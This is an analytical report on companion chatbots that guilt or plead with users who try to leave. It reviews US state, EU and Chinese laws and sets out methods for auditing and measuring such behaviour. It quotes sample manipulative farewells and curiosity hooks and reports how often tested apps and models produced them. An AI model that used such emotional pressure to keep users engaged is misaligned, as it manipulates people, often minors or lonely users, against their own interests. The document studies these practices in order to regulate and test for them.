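The hardest case is an adult who asks for a companion that sincerely begs them to stay. Respect for choice favours allowing it. An operator that allows it should check the user's age, ask for consent in the daytime and not during a goodbye, let that consent expire after a month, and earn nothing from the extra time the user stays. But people who agree to something pleasant in the first week may feel differently in the sixth month, and the users who most want a companion to beg them to stay may also find it hardest to leave.

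On balance, operators shouldn't offer this exception until someone has tested it over months. Adults can still ask for a scene in which the character pleads whenever they like, and the companion can still tell them it enjoyed their company when they leave. They lose only the pleas made when they actually want to go. Some adults would have enjoyed those pleas without being harmed, so the rule restricts them without benefiting them.

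## Laws on guilt appeals and emotional dependence

Washington and Oregon have passed laws against chatbots putting emotional pressure on users who try to leave, but only for users under 18. New York and California have passed broader laws on what a chatbot may say to a minor, which cover many guilt appeals but don't specifically address goodbyes. None of the four laws is in force yet. Three take effect on 1 January 2027, and California's main duties follow on 1 July.

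### Washington and Oregon

Washington enacted HB 2225 on 24 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB2225* (2026). Oregon's governor signed SB 1546 a week later, according to BillSponsor's *Oregon Senate Bill 1546* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the same start date for both laws.

In Washington, an operator must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw a minor into an emotional relationship with a chatbot or prolong one. The Washington State Legislature lists eight such techniques, one of which is "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" after a user indicates that they want to end a conversation, spend less time on the app or delete their account.

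The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has the same three triggers. It covers unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, and any other attempt "to arouse guilt or sympathy in the user".

Read literally, Washington's clause is about a chatbot that pretends to feel guilty, while Oregon's is about one that makes the user feel guilty. A character that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" breaks both rules because it simulates distress. A character that says "After everything I've done for you?" claims no feeling and relies entirely on the user's guilt. Oregon's wording plainly covers this. In Washington, an operator could argue that the character simulated nothing, and the state could answer that the word "including" introduces the list of techniques, so others can count too. Oregon's wording is better here, and other states would do well to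 copy it.

Both clauses apply only after the user signals a wish to leave or cut down. They would not cover the companion that expressed worry about being dropped while its user was talking about his studies, even if he had been 15. Other parts of Washington's list might, such as the ban on promoting exclusive reliance on the chatbot. Oregon also requires measures against statements that simulate "emotional dependence on the user", but only as an example of statements that would lead a reasonable person to think they were talking to a human. An operator could argue that nobody would mistake a clearly labelled AI character for a human.

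Washington's legislators weakened their clause before passing it. An earlier version of the bill required operators to prohibit the techniques, but the later text requires only reasonable measures to prohibit them. This change is sensible because a chatbot's replies vary from run to run, but it means that one plea to one child doesn't prove a violation. The operator can answer that it wrote safe persona instructions, tested them and filtered the output, and that this reply got through anyway. The clause at first applied only when the operator knew that the user was a minor, but the legislators widened it to cover any companion directed to minors as well.

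### New York and California

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo described chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them and make users feel guilty to prolong use. So guilt appeals were part of the reason for the law, but its text has no clause about users leaving.

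The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) instead lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that a chatbot may not have for minors at any point in an interaction. One is output framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions or emotional appeals", whether or not the user prompted it. Others are flattery, suggesting that the chatbot experiences human emotions, and implying that it has a personal relationship with the user. Making Mira say goodbye politely to a 15-year-old would not be enough to comply, because the operator may not offer a 15-year-old a chatbot that acts as a girlfriend or even a friend.

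The ban also protects people whose age the operator hasn't checked. An operator may offer the listed features only if it doesn't know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to confirm that they're an adult. It can't rely on the user's own claim to be one.

The bill's text gives a start date of 1 January 2027, as do Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that one news report gave 1 June, and warns that a memo attached to the governor's approval may change the date.

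California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026 but has no clause about emotional pressure. Morgan Lewis identifies this as a main difference from the Washington and Oregon laws. The state filled much of this gap with SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI supported it.

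The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging a child from taking breaks, claiming to be capable of emotion, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child gets no push notifications and is limited to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit would stop the teenager with four 40-minute sessions before the fourth, and a companion couldn't send a child jealous notifications unless a parent had turned notifications on.

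The act also repeals SB 243's duty to remind known minors to take breaks. It sets no later date for this change, so the repeal seems to take effect in January, six months before the new safeguards.

| | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 | New York S9051B | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | User wants to end a chat, cut use or delete the account | Same | None needed | None needed |
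| Forbidden conduct | Simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment | Unsolicited simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment; other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy | Emotional appeals; suggesting human emotions; implying a personal relationship | Discouraging breaks; claiming to be capable of emotion; encouraging emotional reliance |
| Operator's duty | Reasonable measures | Reasonable measures | Don't provide the feature | Reasonable measures |
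| Who is protected | Minors | Minors | Minors, and users of unchecked age | Minors, and users of undetermined age |
| What the operator must know | That the user is a minor, unless the chatbot is directed to minors | Knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor | Nothing, until it has checked the user's age | Nothing, until it has determined the user's age |
| Remedy | State Consumer Protection Act | Private suit for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; injunction | Attorney general only; up to $25,000 per violation, damages, injunction | Public prosecutors; suit by a child who suffers actual harm, or by a parent |
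| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

### Other states, Europe and China

Tobey and colleagues found that ten of the twelve states with companion laws in September 2026 imposed extra duties on operators towards minors. The exceptions were Rhode Island and New York, and New York has since added such duties. Operators must generally take reasonable measures against manipulation that fosters dependence and against tricks to maximise engagement, such as awarding points. Such wording would often cover a guilt appeal to a child, but operators have more room to dispute this than in Oregon.

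Connecticut is stricter. It forbids operators to offer minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions, even if a filter usually blocks those interactions. California's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

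Colorado requires operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. Its attorney general released proposed rules on 11 August 2026, and Tobey and colleagues think these may shape enforcement. Regulators can clarify a lot while the rules are still proposals, for instance by giving examples of chatbot farewells that would or would not comply.

The EU's AI Act has no rule about goodbyes, but since February 2025 Article 5 has banned some manipulative AI, for adults as well as children. The ban covers systems using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The techniques must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A ban aimed at companion chatbots would be much easier to enforce without the harm requirement,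 since a single plea to stay delays most users by less than a minute.

A separate part of Article 5 bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A 15-year-old is clearly vulnerable due to age. Loneliness isn't on the list, though a lawyer might argue that severe isolation is a social situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so even an uncertain case could worry a large operator.

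The European Commission proposed a further law, the KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it, so it does not protect children yet.

China's measures on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, require operators to act when a user of any age shows signs of excessive dependence. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 also required companion services to offer an easy way out, forbade them to obstruct users who chose to leave, and told them to stop promptly when a user asked to leave by button or keyword. Such a rule applies whatever emotion the character appeals to, so it works against attempts to keep users by making them curious as well as by making them feel guilty.

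### Cases under older laws

Consumer-protection law already bans unfair and deceptive business practices, so prosecutors can act without a law specific to companion chatbots. According to the California committee, 42 state attorneys general wrote to major AI developers about outputs that undermine people's autonomy, and their examples included manipulating users to increase retention. The letter is a warning and not a ruling, but it shows how these officials would argue a case about chatbots that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

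In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI under the state's consumer-protection act over harm to children. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, and Levy reports that they accuse it of breaking consumer-protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. According to a staff summary for the Oregon Legislative Assembly, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, has ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they measure and monitor effects on children and teenagers. The orders are requests for information, not accusations of lawbreaking.

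In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance and other advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the maker of Replika, for deceptive marketing and for design that encourages emotional dependence. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million the same year, but for its handling of personal data and its lack of age checks. The authority could prove these privacy breaches without measuring users' emotional attachment.

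These cases involve suicide and other matters much more serious than a chatbot making a user feel guilty for saying good night. They are unlikely to settle whether a guilt appeal is unlawful in itself, because a court can decide them on other grounds.

### Three messages under the laws

Suppose it's August 2027, when all four state laws are due to be in force. A companion app sends these messages to users who have just said good night:

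- "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" to a 15-year-old.
- The same words to a 40-year-old.
- "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" to the 15-year-old.

The operator knows the teenager's age. In this table, "covered" means that the law forbids this kind of message or requires measures against it. The entries are interpretations, since no court has yet applied these clauses to a farewell.

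| Law | Guilt appeal, aged 15 | Guilt appeal, aged 40 | Curiosity hook, aged 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Covered | Not covered | Arguable |
| Oregon | Covered | Not covered | Arguable, but weak |
| New York | Covered | Covered only if the operator hasn't checked the user's age | Arguable |
| California SB 1119 | Probably covered | Probably covered, but only if the operator hasn't determined the user's age | Arguable |
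| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Arguable | Arguable, but weaker | Probably not covered |
| General American consumer law | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable, but weak |

Washington's and Oregon's laws clearly cover the guilt appeal to the teenager, because it simulates distress in response to a goodbye. In New York, it counts as an emotional appeal. California's law is slightly less certain to apply, because the plea only implies that the chatbot has feelings, but "please don't leave" also discourages a break.

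If the operator didn't know the user was 15, the answers would differ between states. In Washington, the operator of an app for general audiences could say it didn't know the user was a minor. In Oregon, a user who mentions a maths test and a curfew has probably given the operator "reason to believe" that they are a minor.

The Washington and Oregon clauses don't protect a 40-year-old user, except in the unusual case of an adult using a Washington app directed to minors. New York and California protect them almost incidentally, and only until the operator establishes that they are an adult. After that, these laws allow the character to plead with them.

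The remaining option is general consumer law. Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. A prosecutor would have to show that the chatbot's nightly pleas cause substantial injury, and the operator would answer that the user could close the app. A deception claim looks even weaker, because the user knows the chatbot is a program and probably doesn't believe it exists solely for them.

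The hook is the most troubling case because it kept people chatting much longer in the farewell experiments. It doesn't express distress or appeal to guilt, but Washington could argue that it prolongs an emotional relationship or is a statement "designed to discourage taking breaks". In Oregon, it might count as part of a "system of rewards" meant to maximise time, although a single teaser would be hard to call a system.

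New York forbids engagement optimisation that overrides a chatbot's "safety guardrails". This perversely favours operators that never wrote a guardrail about goodbyes, because only an operator that has one can break this rule by using a hook that overrides it to keep a departing user talking. The state would do better to argue that a character implies a personal relationship when it says it wants to tell the user something.

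Legislators could close the gap by adding a few words to Oregon's clause to cover any reply that withholds information or a reward to delay the user's exit.

### Vague terms

Companies object most to the laws' wording. JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* warns that Oregon's undefined terms could apply to businesses that never meant to offer a companion chatbot. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* criticises both north-western laws for not clearly distinguishing companion chatbots from customer-service bots that remember their users.

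Oregon's definition is also too narrow. A system counts as a companion only if it remembers past sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeps up a personal dialogue. An operator could remove the unprompted questions, still let the chatbot plead with users, and argue that the law no longer applies.

New York's terms are the broadest. The Future of Privacy Forum, as Brinsa reports, cites a chatbot telling a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which might be encouragement or forbidden flattery. The law also restricts a chatbot's use of personal information from earlier sessions, so a child who mentioned a peanut allergy yesterday might get no warning today about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. Because the features are unsafe "at any point", one unexpected sentence might violate the law.

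The legislature made some of this vagueness worse. The January version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), treated flattery as unsafe only if the chatbot put it above the user's safety. The final version forbids flattery without that condition. But the legislature also dropped a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" that would have made nearly every assistant unlawful for children.

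The objection is much weaker against the rules on leaving. When a chatbot answers "good night" with "I need you", the guilt appeal is easy to recognise, and an operator that can't tell whether a milder line is lawful can use a plainer one. New York's attorney general can also issue regulations stating that ordinary encouragement is allowed.

How Oregon courts will count violations is less clear, because the statute doesn't settle the question. If every plea is a separate violation, a teenager whose companion chatbot pleads nightly for a year could claim $365,000. If the violation is the operator's failure to take reasonable measures, the same teenager might get $1,000. An award of $365,000 could ruin a small company, but $1,000 would have little effect on a large one.

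### Age checks

A law that protects only minors gives operators a reason either to find out which users are minors or to avoid finding out. Washington's law depends on whether the operator knows a user is a minor, which gives operators a reason not to ask, at least if their apps aren't directed to minors. Oregon reduces this incentive by including operators that have reason to believe a user is a minor. New York removes it by requiring operators to check users' ages first.

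The Business Council of New York State objects in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier draft, that mandatory age checks contradict the bill's own "actual knowledge" standard. But the two can be compatible, because the operator must check every user's age but isn't liable if a 15-year-old gets past a proper check without its knowledge.

The stronger complaint is about privacy. To keep a romantic companion chatbot, an adult in New York must let its operator establish their age, which is sensitive on an app where people discuss sex and despair. The law limits the privacy risk by requiring operators to offer more than one method, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and to delete the data immediately after the check. California lets operators either use an age signal from the device's operating system or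 app store, so that each app doesn't have to examine documents, or treat every user as a child.

Operators would not need to check users' ages for goodbyes if they dropped guilt appeals for everyone and had characters say something like "Sleep well" instead. Age checks are necessary only for features that a legislature wants to allow for adults but not for children, such as romance.

### Free speech

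Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, thinks New York's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. The First Amendment restricts laws that single out speech for its content, even when legislators want to protect children. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. A companion chatbot's lines are somewhat like a game's script.

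Courts have not yet resolved whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case won't produce a final ruling on the question.

The ban on a chatbot's "personal opinions" seems to be the part of New York's law most open to legal challenge. It would stop a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old that it prefers one translation of Homer to another, which has little to do with safety. Oregon's clause is easier to defend because it concerns how a business treats a customer who is trying to stop using its product. States already regulate how companies handle cancellations, and hardly anyone considers hiding a cancel button an expression of opinion. An operator could still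 argue that Oregon's clause forbids certain words because of the feelings they express, and a court might agree.

### Adults

IAPP's *A view from DC* says these bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness". Their protections are almost entirely for children, but the participants in the farewell experiments were adults, as were many of the users whose companions made them feel guilty.

It makes sense to limit bans on romantic or emotional companions to minors, but a ban on pressuring users to stay when they try to leave needn't have the same limit. Legislators seem to have combined the two, so adults don't get even the narrower protection.

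A state could separate them with a single sentence:

> When a user of any age indicates that they want to stop, to cut down or to delete their account, an operator must take reasonable measures to prevent its companion chatbot from simulating distress, trying to arouse guilt or sympathy, or withholding something to delay them.

Like the clause for model specifications, it would need exceptions for crisis messages and fiction, but it wouldn't require the operator to know anyone's age.

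### Proving dependence

A law against causing emotional dependence would be very hard to enforce. A user may have been lonely before they installed the app, and the trials of companion use found no simple link that a court could apply to one person. Washington's list includes "inappropriate emotional dependence" without defining it, so an operator and a prosecutor could call equally qualified psychologists who disagree.

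The clauses on leaving don't require proof of harm, because they forbid a kind of message whatever its effect. But a family that sues must still prove harm. Oregon requires a loss of money or property "or other injury in fact", which may or may not include a teenager's guilt. California requires actual harm. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* describes a private right of action, but the state's Consumer Protection Act limits private suits to injuries to business or property. A family there could sue over a subscription renewed or a virtual gift bought under pressure, but not over prolonged anxiety alone.

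The first draft of New York's law would have let families sue for punitive damages. If a user had harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the harm unless the company showed otherwise. The final law has neither provision. Only the attorney general can enforce it, though the office doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. How well this works may depend on whether the office has the staff and interest to pursue cases.

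An attorney general enforcing a rule on how chatbots respond to goodbyes can collect evidence unusually easily. Investigators can register a test account as a 15-year-old's, say good night a few hundred times, and save the replies.

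## Testing whether the safeguards work

Operators can run the same farewell test on their own apps before an attorney general does. De Freitas and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025, and their audit is still the best model to follow. But it covered only the first goodbye in a new, typed conversation, so an app could pass and still plead with everyone who has used it for a month.

### An audit, step by step

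The auditor should write down which replies will count as failures before collecting any. The 2025 audit's count of guilt appeals more than doubles under a broader definition, so an auditor who settles the definition afterwards can largely choose the result.

Next, the auditor chooses which characters to test. On an app with millions of them, the auditor needs two samples. The first estimates what users encounter, so it should match actual use, with a character that has a tenth of all conversations getting a tenth of the tests. The second shows how bad the replies can get, so it should consist of characters likely to fail, such as those whose descriptions mention jealousy or devotion. The auditor should report the two results separately, because an average of them wouldn't describe any real group of users.

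An AI model then plays the user. *CompanionSafe* builds its simulated users from 23 attributes, including age, mood and money troubles. It compared models for this role and chose the one that provoked the most failures. That helps to find faults, but it is a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users encounter them. For an estimate, the simulated user should write as real users do, for example by typing only "gn" (good night) before leaving.

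A comparison group also helps. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had an AI model play users who grew steadily more attached to a chatbot, then play the same users without the growing attachment. The difference between the two shows how the attachment itself affects the chatbot's behavior.

The test goodbyes should also vary. Some should be plain ("I'm off to bed"), some should be vague ("I should probably sleep"), and some should mention another person ("dinner with my sister"). A few should suggest that the user is in danger. Otherwise, an app that answers every message with "Good night" would pass all the tests, even though users in danger need a different reply.

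The auditor also needs to vary how long the user and the character have known each other. In *CompanionSafe*, the share of conversations with unsafe behaviour rose from 9.8% after one turn to 28.1% after seven, on average across ten models. Only 16% of the failures in the seven-turn conversations began with the first reply. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that models get worse as they go on, but a short test does miss many failures. In a farewell audit, the auditor could say goodbye after 4, 50 and 500 messages, with the longer histories spread over several days.

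Two people should then code the replies without knowing which app or version produced them. The 2025 audit left out the few replies on which its two raters disagreed. But raters tend to disagree on borderline cases, so a third person should settle the disagreements and the auditor should report how many there were.

Simple percentage agreement can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose each rater flags two replies out of 200, but not the same two. They agree on 196 replies, or 98%, without agreeing on a single failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

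κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Chance alone would produce 98.02% agreement here, so kappa is about −0.01, and the raters agreed no more often than if they had flagged replies at random.

Finally, the auditor reports each rate with its uncertainty. The 2025 audit used 200 goodbyes per app and found rates of 31% for Replika and 26.5% for Character.AI. The 95% confidence intervals are about 25% to 38% for Replika and 21% to 33% for Character.AI. A gap this size could easily arise by chance, so this evidence isn't enough to rank the two apps.

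### What the 2025 audit left out

Six additions would bring the audit closer to how people use these apps:

| Addition | How to test it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Long histories | Keep accounts active for weeks, or use chat logs that users have donated | Pleading that appears only once the relationship is established |
| Repeated goodbyes | Say goodbye again after each reply, up to three times | Pressure in the second or third reply |
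| Account deletion | Tell the character about it, then go through the deletion screens | A plea from the character, or extra obstacles |
| Notifications | Stay away for a day, a week and a month, and save every message | Loneliness, reproach or a withheld secret |
| Voice | Have people listen to recordings as well as read transcripts | A hurt tone, even if the words are "OK, good night" |
| Minors' accounts | Have adult testers register as 15-year-olds, or mention school on an account of unstated age | Anything the law forbids for minors, or a failure to notice the hints |

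Long histories are the most expensive of these to test and probably the most important. An auditor can't fully replace them by pasting an old conversation into a new account, because many apps keep separate memories of the user that also affect the reply. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users delete a companion's memories or reset the relationship without guilt or emotional pressure. This suggests testing those exits too, since a character could object to either.

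A farewell audit should report results for minors' accounts separately. Singh and colleagues left minors out of their test partly because they would have had to score the same reply differently for a child, which would have made models harder to compare. An audit can avoid this problem by never averaging minors' results with adults'.

### What a clean result means

Flourish, the wellness app in the 2025 audit, produced no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that 200 independent goodbyes all pass is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure.

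How much this matters depends on the size of the service. The table assumes an app that receives 2 million goodbyes a day:

| Goodbyes tested, all clean | Highest plausible rate | Manipulative replies a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 200 |

The true number could be far lower, even zero, but an operator of that size can't rule out 30,000 pleas a day from 200 clean replies. A single failure, though, would prove that the fault exists.

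The rule also requires independent trials, which ten goodbyes to the same character are not, since a character that lets the user go once will probably do so again. The effective number of trials is roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of goodbyes per character and *r* is the correlation between replies from the same character. With 20 characters, ten goodbyes each and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 trials are equivalent to about 54 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1.5% to about 5.6%. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore test many characters a few times each.

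### Why most alarms can be false

Software can send 30,000 goodbyes overnight, but two people who spend ten seconds on each reply would need about 167 hours between them to read the answers. Operators therefore use a classifier, a program that labels each reply as manipulative or acceptable. Suppose it has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 95% of manipulative replies, and 95% specificity, meaning that it passes 95% of acceptable ones. If 1% of the 2 million replies are manipulative, a day's results look like this:

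| | Manipulative | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19,000 | 99,000 | 118,000 |
| No alarm | 1,000 | 1,881,000 | 1,882,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,980,000 | 2,000,000 |

Only 19,000 of the 118,000 replies that the classifier flags are manipulative, about 16%. It wrongly flags a small share of acceptable replies, but those outnumber manipulative ones 99 to 1.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the operator does with an alarm. If the software replaces a flagged reply with "Good night, sleep well", 99,000 users may get a plainer farewell. That seems acceptable, provided the software never replaces a chatbot's question about suicide, which can look like a plea to stay. If the operator uses alarms to remove characters or warn their creators, it would be wrong five times out of six, so a person should check each alarm first.

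The alarms also exaggerate the problem in a report, because the classifier flags 5.9% of replies when only 1% are manipulative. An auditor who knows the classifier's accuracy can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90, or 1%. But a small error in the assumed specificity can change the estimate a lot. If the specificity is really 94% and the auditor assumes 95%, the estimate is 2.1%, more than double the true rate. People should therefore read a random sample of the replies the classifier passed as well as those it flagged.

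Classifiers for manipulation are probably well short of 95%. *CompanionSafe* trained one for companion chatbots, and it scored 46 out of 100 for manipulation on F1, which combines the share of failures a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Three general-purpose models scored between 30 and 36. Some of that classifier's errors were probably manipulative replies that it labeled as another kind of harm. However, about 62% of the test examples were unsafe, and on an app where only 1% of replies are unsafe, a much larger share of alarms would be false.

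### What developers and researchers already test

OpenAI has published the longest series of results on emotional reliance, its term for emotional dependence. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which users show signs of unhealthy attachment. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version.

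The model clearly improved on these conversations, but the test exaggerates how bad the earlier version was in normal use. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It also used AI models to do the grading. Clinicians who compared GPT-5's replies with those of the older GPT-4o found a good but less dramatic improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable replies.

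In 2026, OpenAI moved to a harder test in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model says and tries to draw it into a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these shares of acceptable messages on emotional reliance:

| Model | Acceptable messages |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% |

Newer models weren't always better, so an operator that builds on one of these models should repeat its own farewell tests at every update. A high score per message can also hide failures in many conversations. If 95.3% of replies pass and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has a 62% chance of at least one failure. Failures probably cluster, which would make the real figure lower.

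OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and on a separate test of emotional reliance for users under 18.

OpenAI's voice models show that a test score can rise without a matching gain for real users. In the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the main model scored 91% on invented prompts about emotional reliance, up from 72% for its predecessor. On prompts from real users, it scored 82%, down from 88%, though the drop could be chance. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that real users keep trying to steer the model.

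All these scores are for emotional reliance as a whole, so they don't reveal how often a model resists a goodbye. The same is true of the main tests from outside researchers:

| Test | Length | How it covers leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Up to 12 turns | Distress when a session ends is part of one of seven signals | Six of eight models reinforced attachment significantly more when users escalated in every way at once |
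| *CompanionSafe* | One to seven turns | Manipulation is one of 13 kinds of harm | Average unsafe rates from 3.8% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 43.2% (Qwen3-32B) |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Mostly the opening message | Engagement hooks are one of nine faults | Violations in 13.8% of checks for Grok-4.7, 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 |

Three earlier tests are also often cited. Singh and colleagues describe INTIMA as a set of 368 single messages covering 31 companionship behaviours. Among the models it tested, including Gemma-3 and Claude-4, more replies reinforced companionship than kept a boundary. DarkBench's "user retention" category mainly checks whether a chatbot tries to make friends with the user, so Mira could fail it by being friendly even if she never pressured anyone to stay. HumaneBench scores replies against principles of humane design. It also tests what models do when instructed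 to disregard those principles, which is closer to the situation of a model with a clingy persona. *EUDAIMONIA* criticises both DarkBench and HumaneBench for relying largely on synthetic data, and takes its own messages from real ChatGPT conversations or rewrites of them.

A developer's rank on these tests reveals little about the companions built on its models. Grok-4.7 has the lowest violation rate in *EUDAIMONIA*, but that test uses the model without a persona such as Ani, the Grok app's jealous companion. Operators need to test the character that users meet, with its full instructions and memory.

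### How far the graders agree

AI models grade most of these tests, and some of them agree closely with human graders. The AI judge in *CompanionSafe* agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.95, though its task was easier than that of the same project's classifier because it checked each conversation for one known fault. The ranking in *EUDAIMONIA* barely changed when models from other companies did the judging.

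The two judges used by Singh and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, ranked the 800 conversations similarly, with a correlation of 0.80. But much of that agreement came from large differences between the models under test. Among conversations with the same model, the average correlation was only 0.47. On whether an escalating user changed a model's behaviour, the two judges led to opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 comparisons. An operator that compares its old farewells with its new ones is also looking for a change in behaviour within one app, so a judge that ranks different apps correctly may still be wrong about whether the update helped.

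The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI also disagreed with one another, reaching the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 97% from an automated grader therefore measures how well the model follows OpenAI's written criteria, and doesn't mean that 97% of clinicians would approve. Farewells should be easier to judge than therapy-like conversations because raters can clearly tell whether a reply asks a question, but they will still disagree about replies like "I'll miss you."

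### Which product metrics reveal harm

An operator also has data that no outside auditor can see. The most useful is post-farewell engagement, the time, messages or words a user spends after saying goodbye. If the safeguards work, it should fall. The operator should look at the longest delays as well as the average, which can hide a few users who stay for minutes. Other useful signs are:

- how many times a user says goodbye before the session ends
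- how many users start to delete their account, talk to the character and then stop
- how many apologise to the character for leaving
- how many turn off notifications from the character.

Session length and retention can improve when a chatbot makes users feel guilty about leaving. On an app with 2 million goodbyes a day, the 26 seconds that a guilt appeal added in the farewell experiments would add up to more than 14,000 hours of use daily. A manager who looked only at total hours would conclude that the pleading version was better and might release it to everyone. Operators should subtract post-farewell time from any engagement figure used for product decisions, staff bonuses or model tuning.

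It is better to test how easily users could end a conversation than how long it lasted, because long use doesn't prove harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, uses a classifier whose rules don't count a conversation as dependent merely because it is long or intense. The rules treat affection for the AI separately.

An operator can also test an update before release on real conversations that ended in a goodbye. OpenAI uses a similar method for other harms. It takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, has the new model write a new final reply, and counts the violations. When OpenAI checked the method on disallowed content, the estimated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. With users' permission, a companion operator could take 30,000 conversations that ended in a goodbye and see how the new version would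 have answered. This would test the update with real characters and real histories, but it would capture only the first reply to each goodbye.

### A trial of two farewells

Only a randomised trial, not these measurements, could establish whether users are better off weeks later. A good first trial would compare the sign-offs "I'll miss you. Sleep well." and "I enjoyed tonight. Sleep well.", because neither is likely to do serious harm.

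The operator would recruit adults who have used the app for at least three months and tell them that the study varies how characters talk. It would assign each person one farewell for eight weeks rather than changing it at each goodbye, because a user who heard "I'll miss you" on Monday may still feel guilty on Tuesday. Independent researchers would survey everyone at the start, after eight weeks and a month later. They would publish which outcome matters most before the study begins.

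Guilt is a sensible main outcome to measure. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) develops a questionnaire with items on feeling guilty when neglecting the AI and on wanting to comfort its negative emotions. A survey of users should also cover loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) discusses a dependence scale that measures whether people feel "uneasy, anxious, or upset" when they can't use a chatbot.

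The survey at the start matters because unhappiness and dependence often occur together. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, one user was sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". With only one survey, researchers couldn't tell whether the companion had caused that sadness or the user had turned to it because of that sadness.

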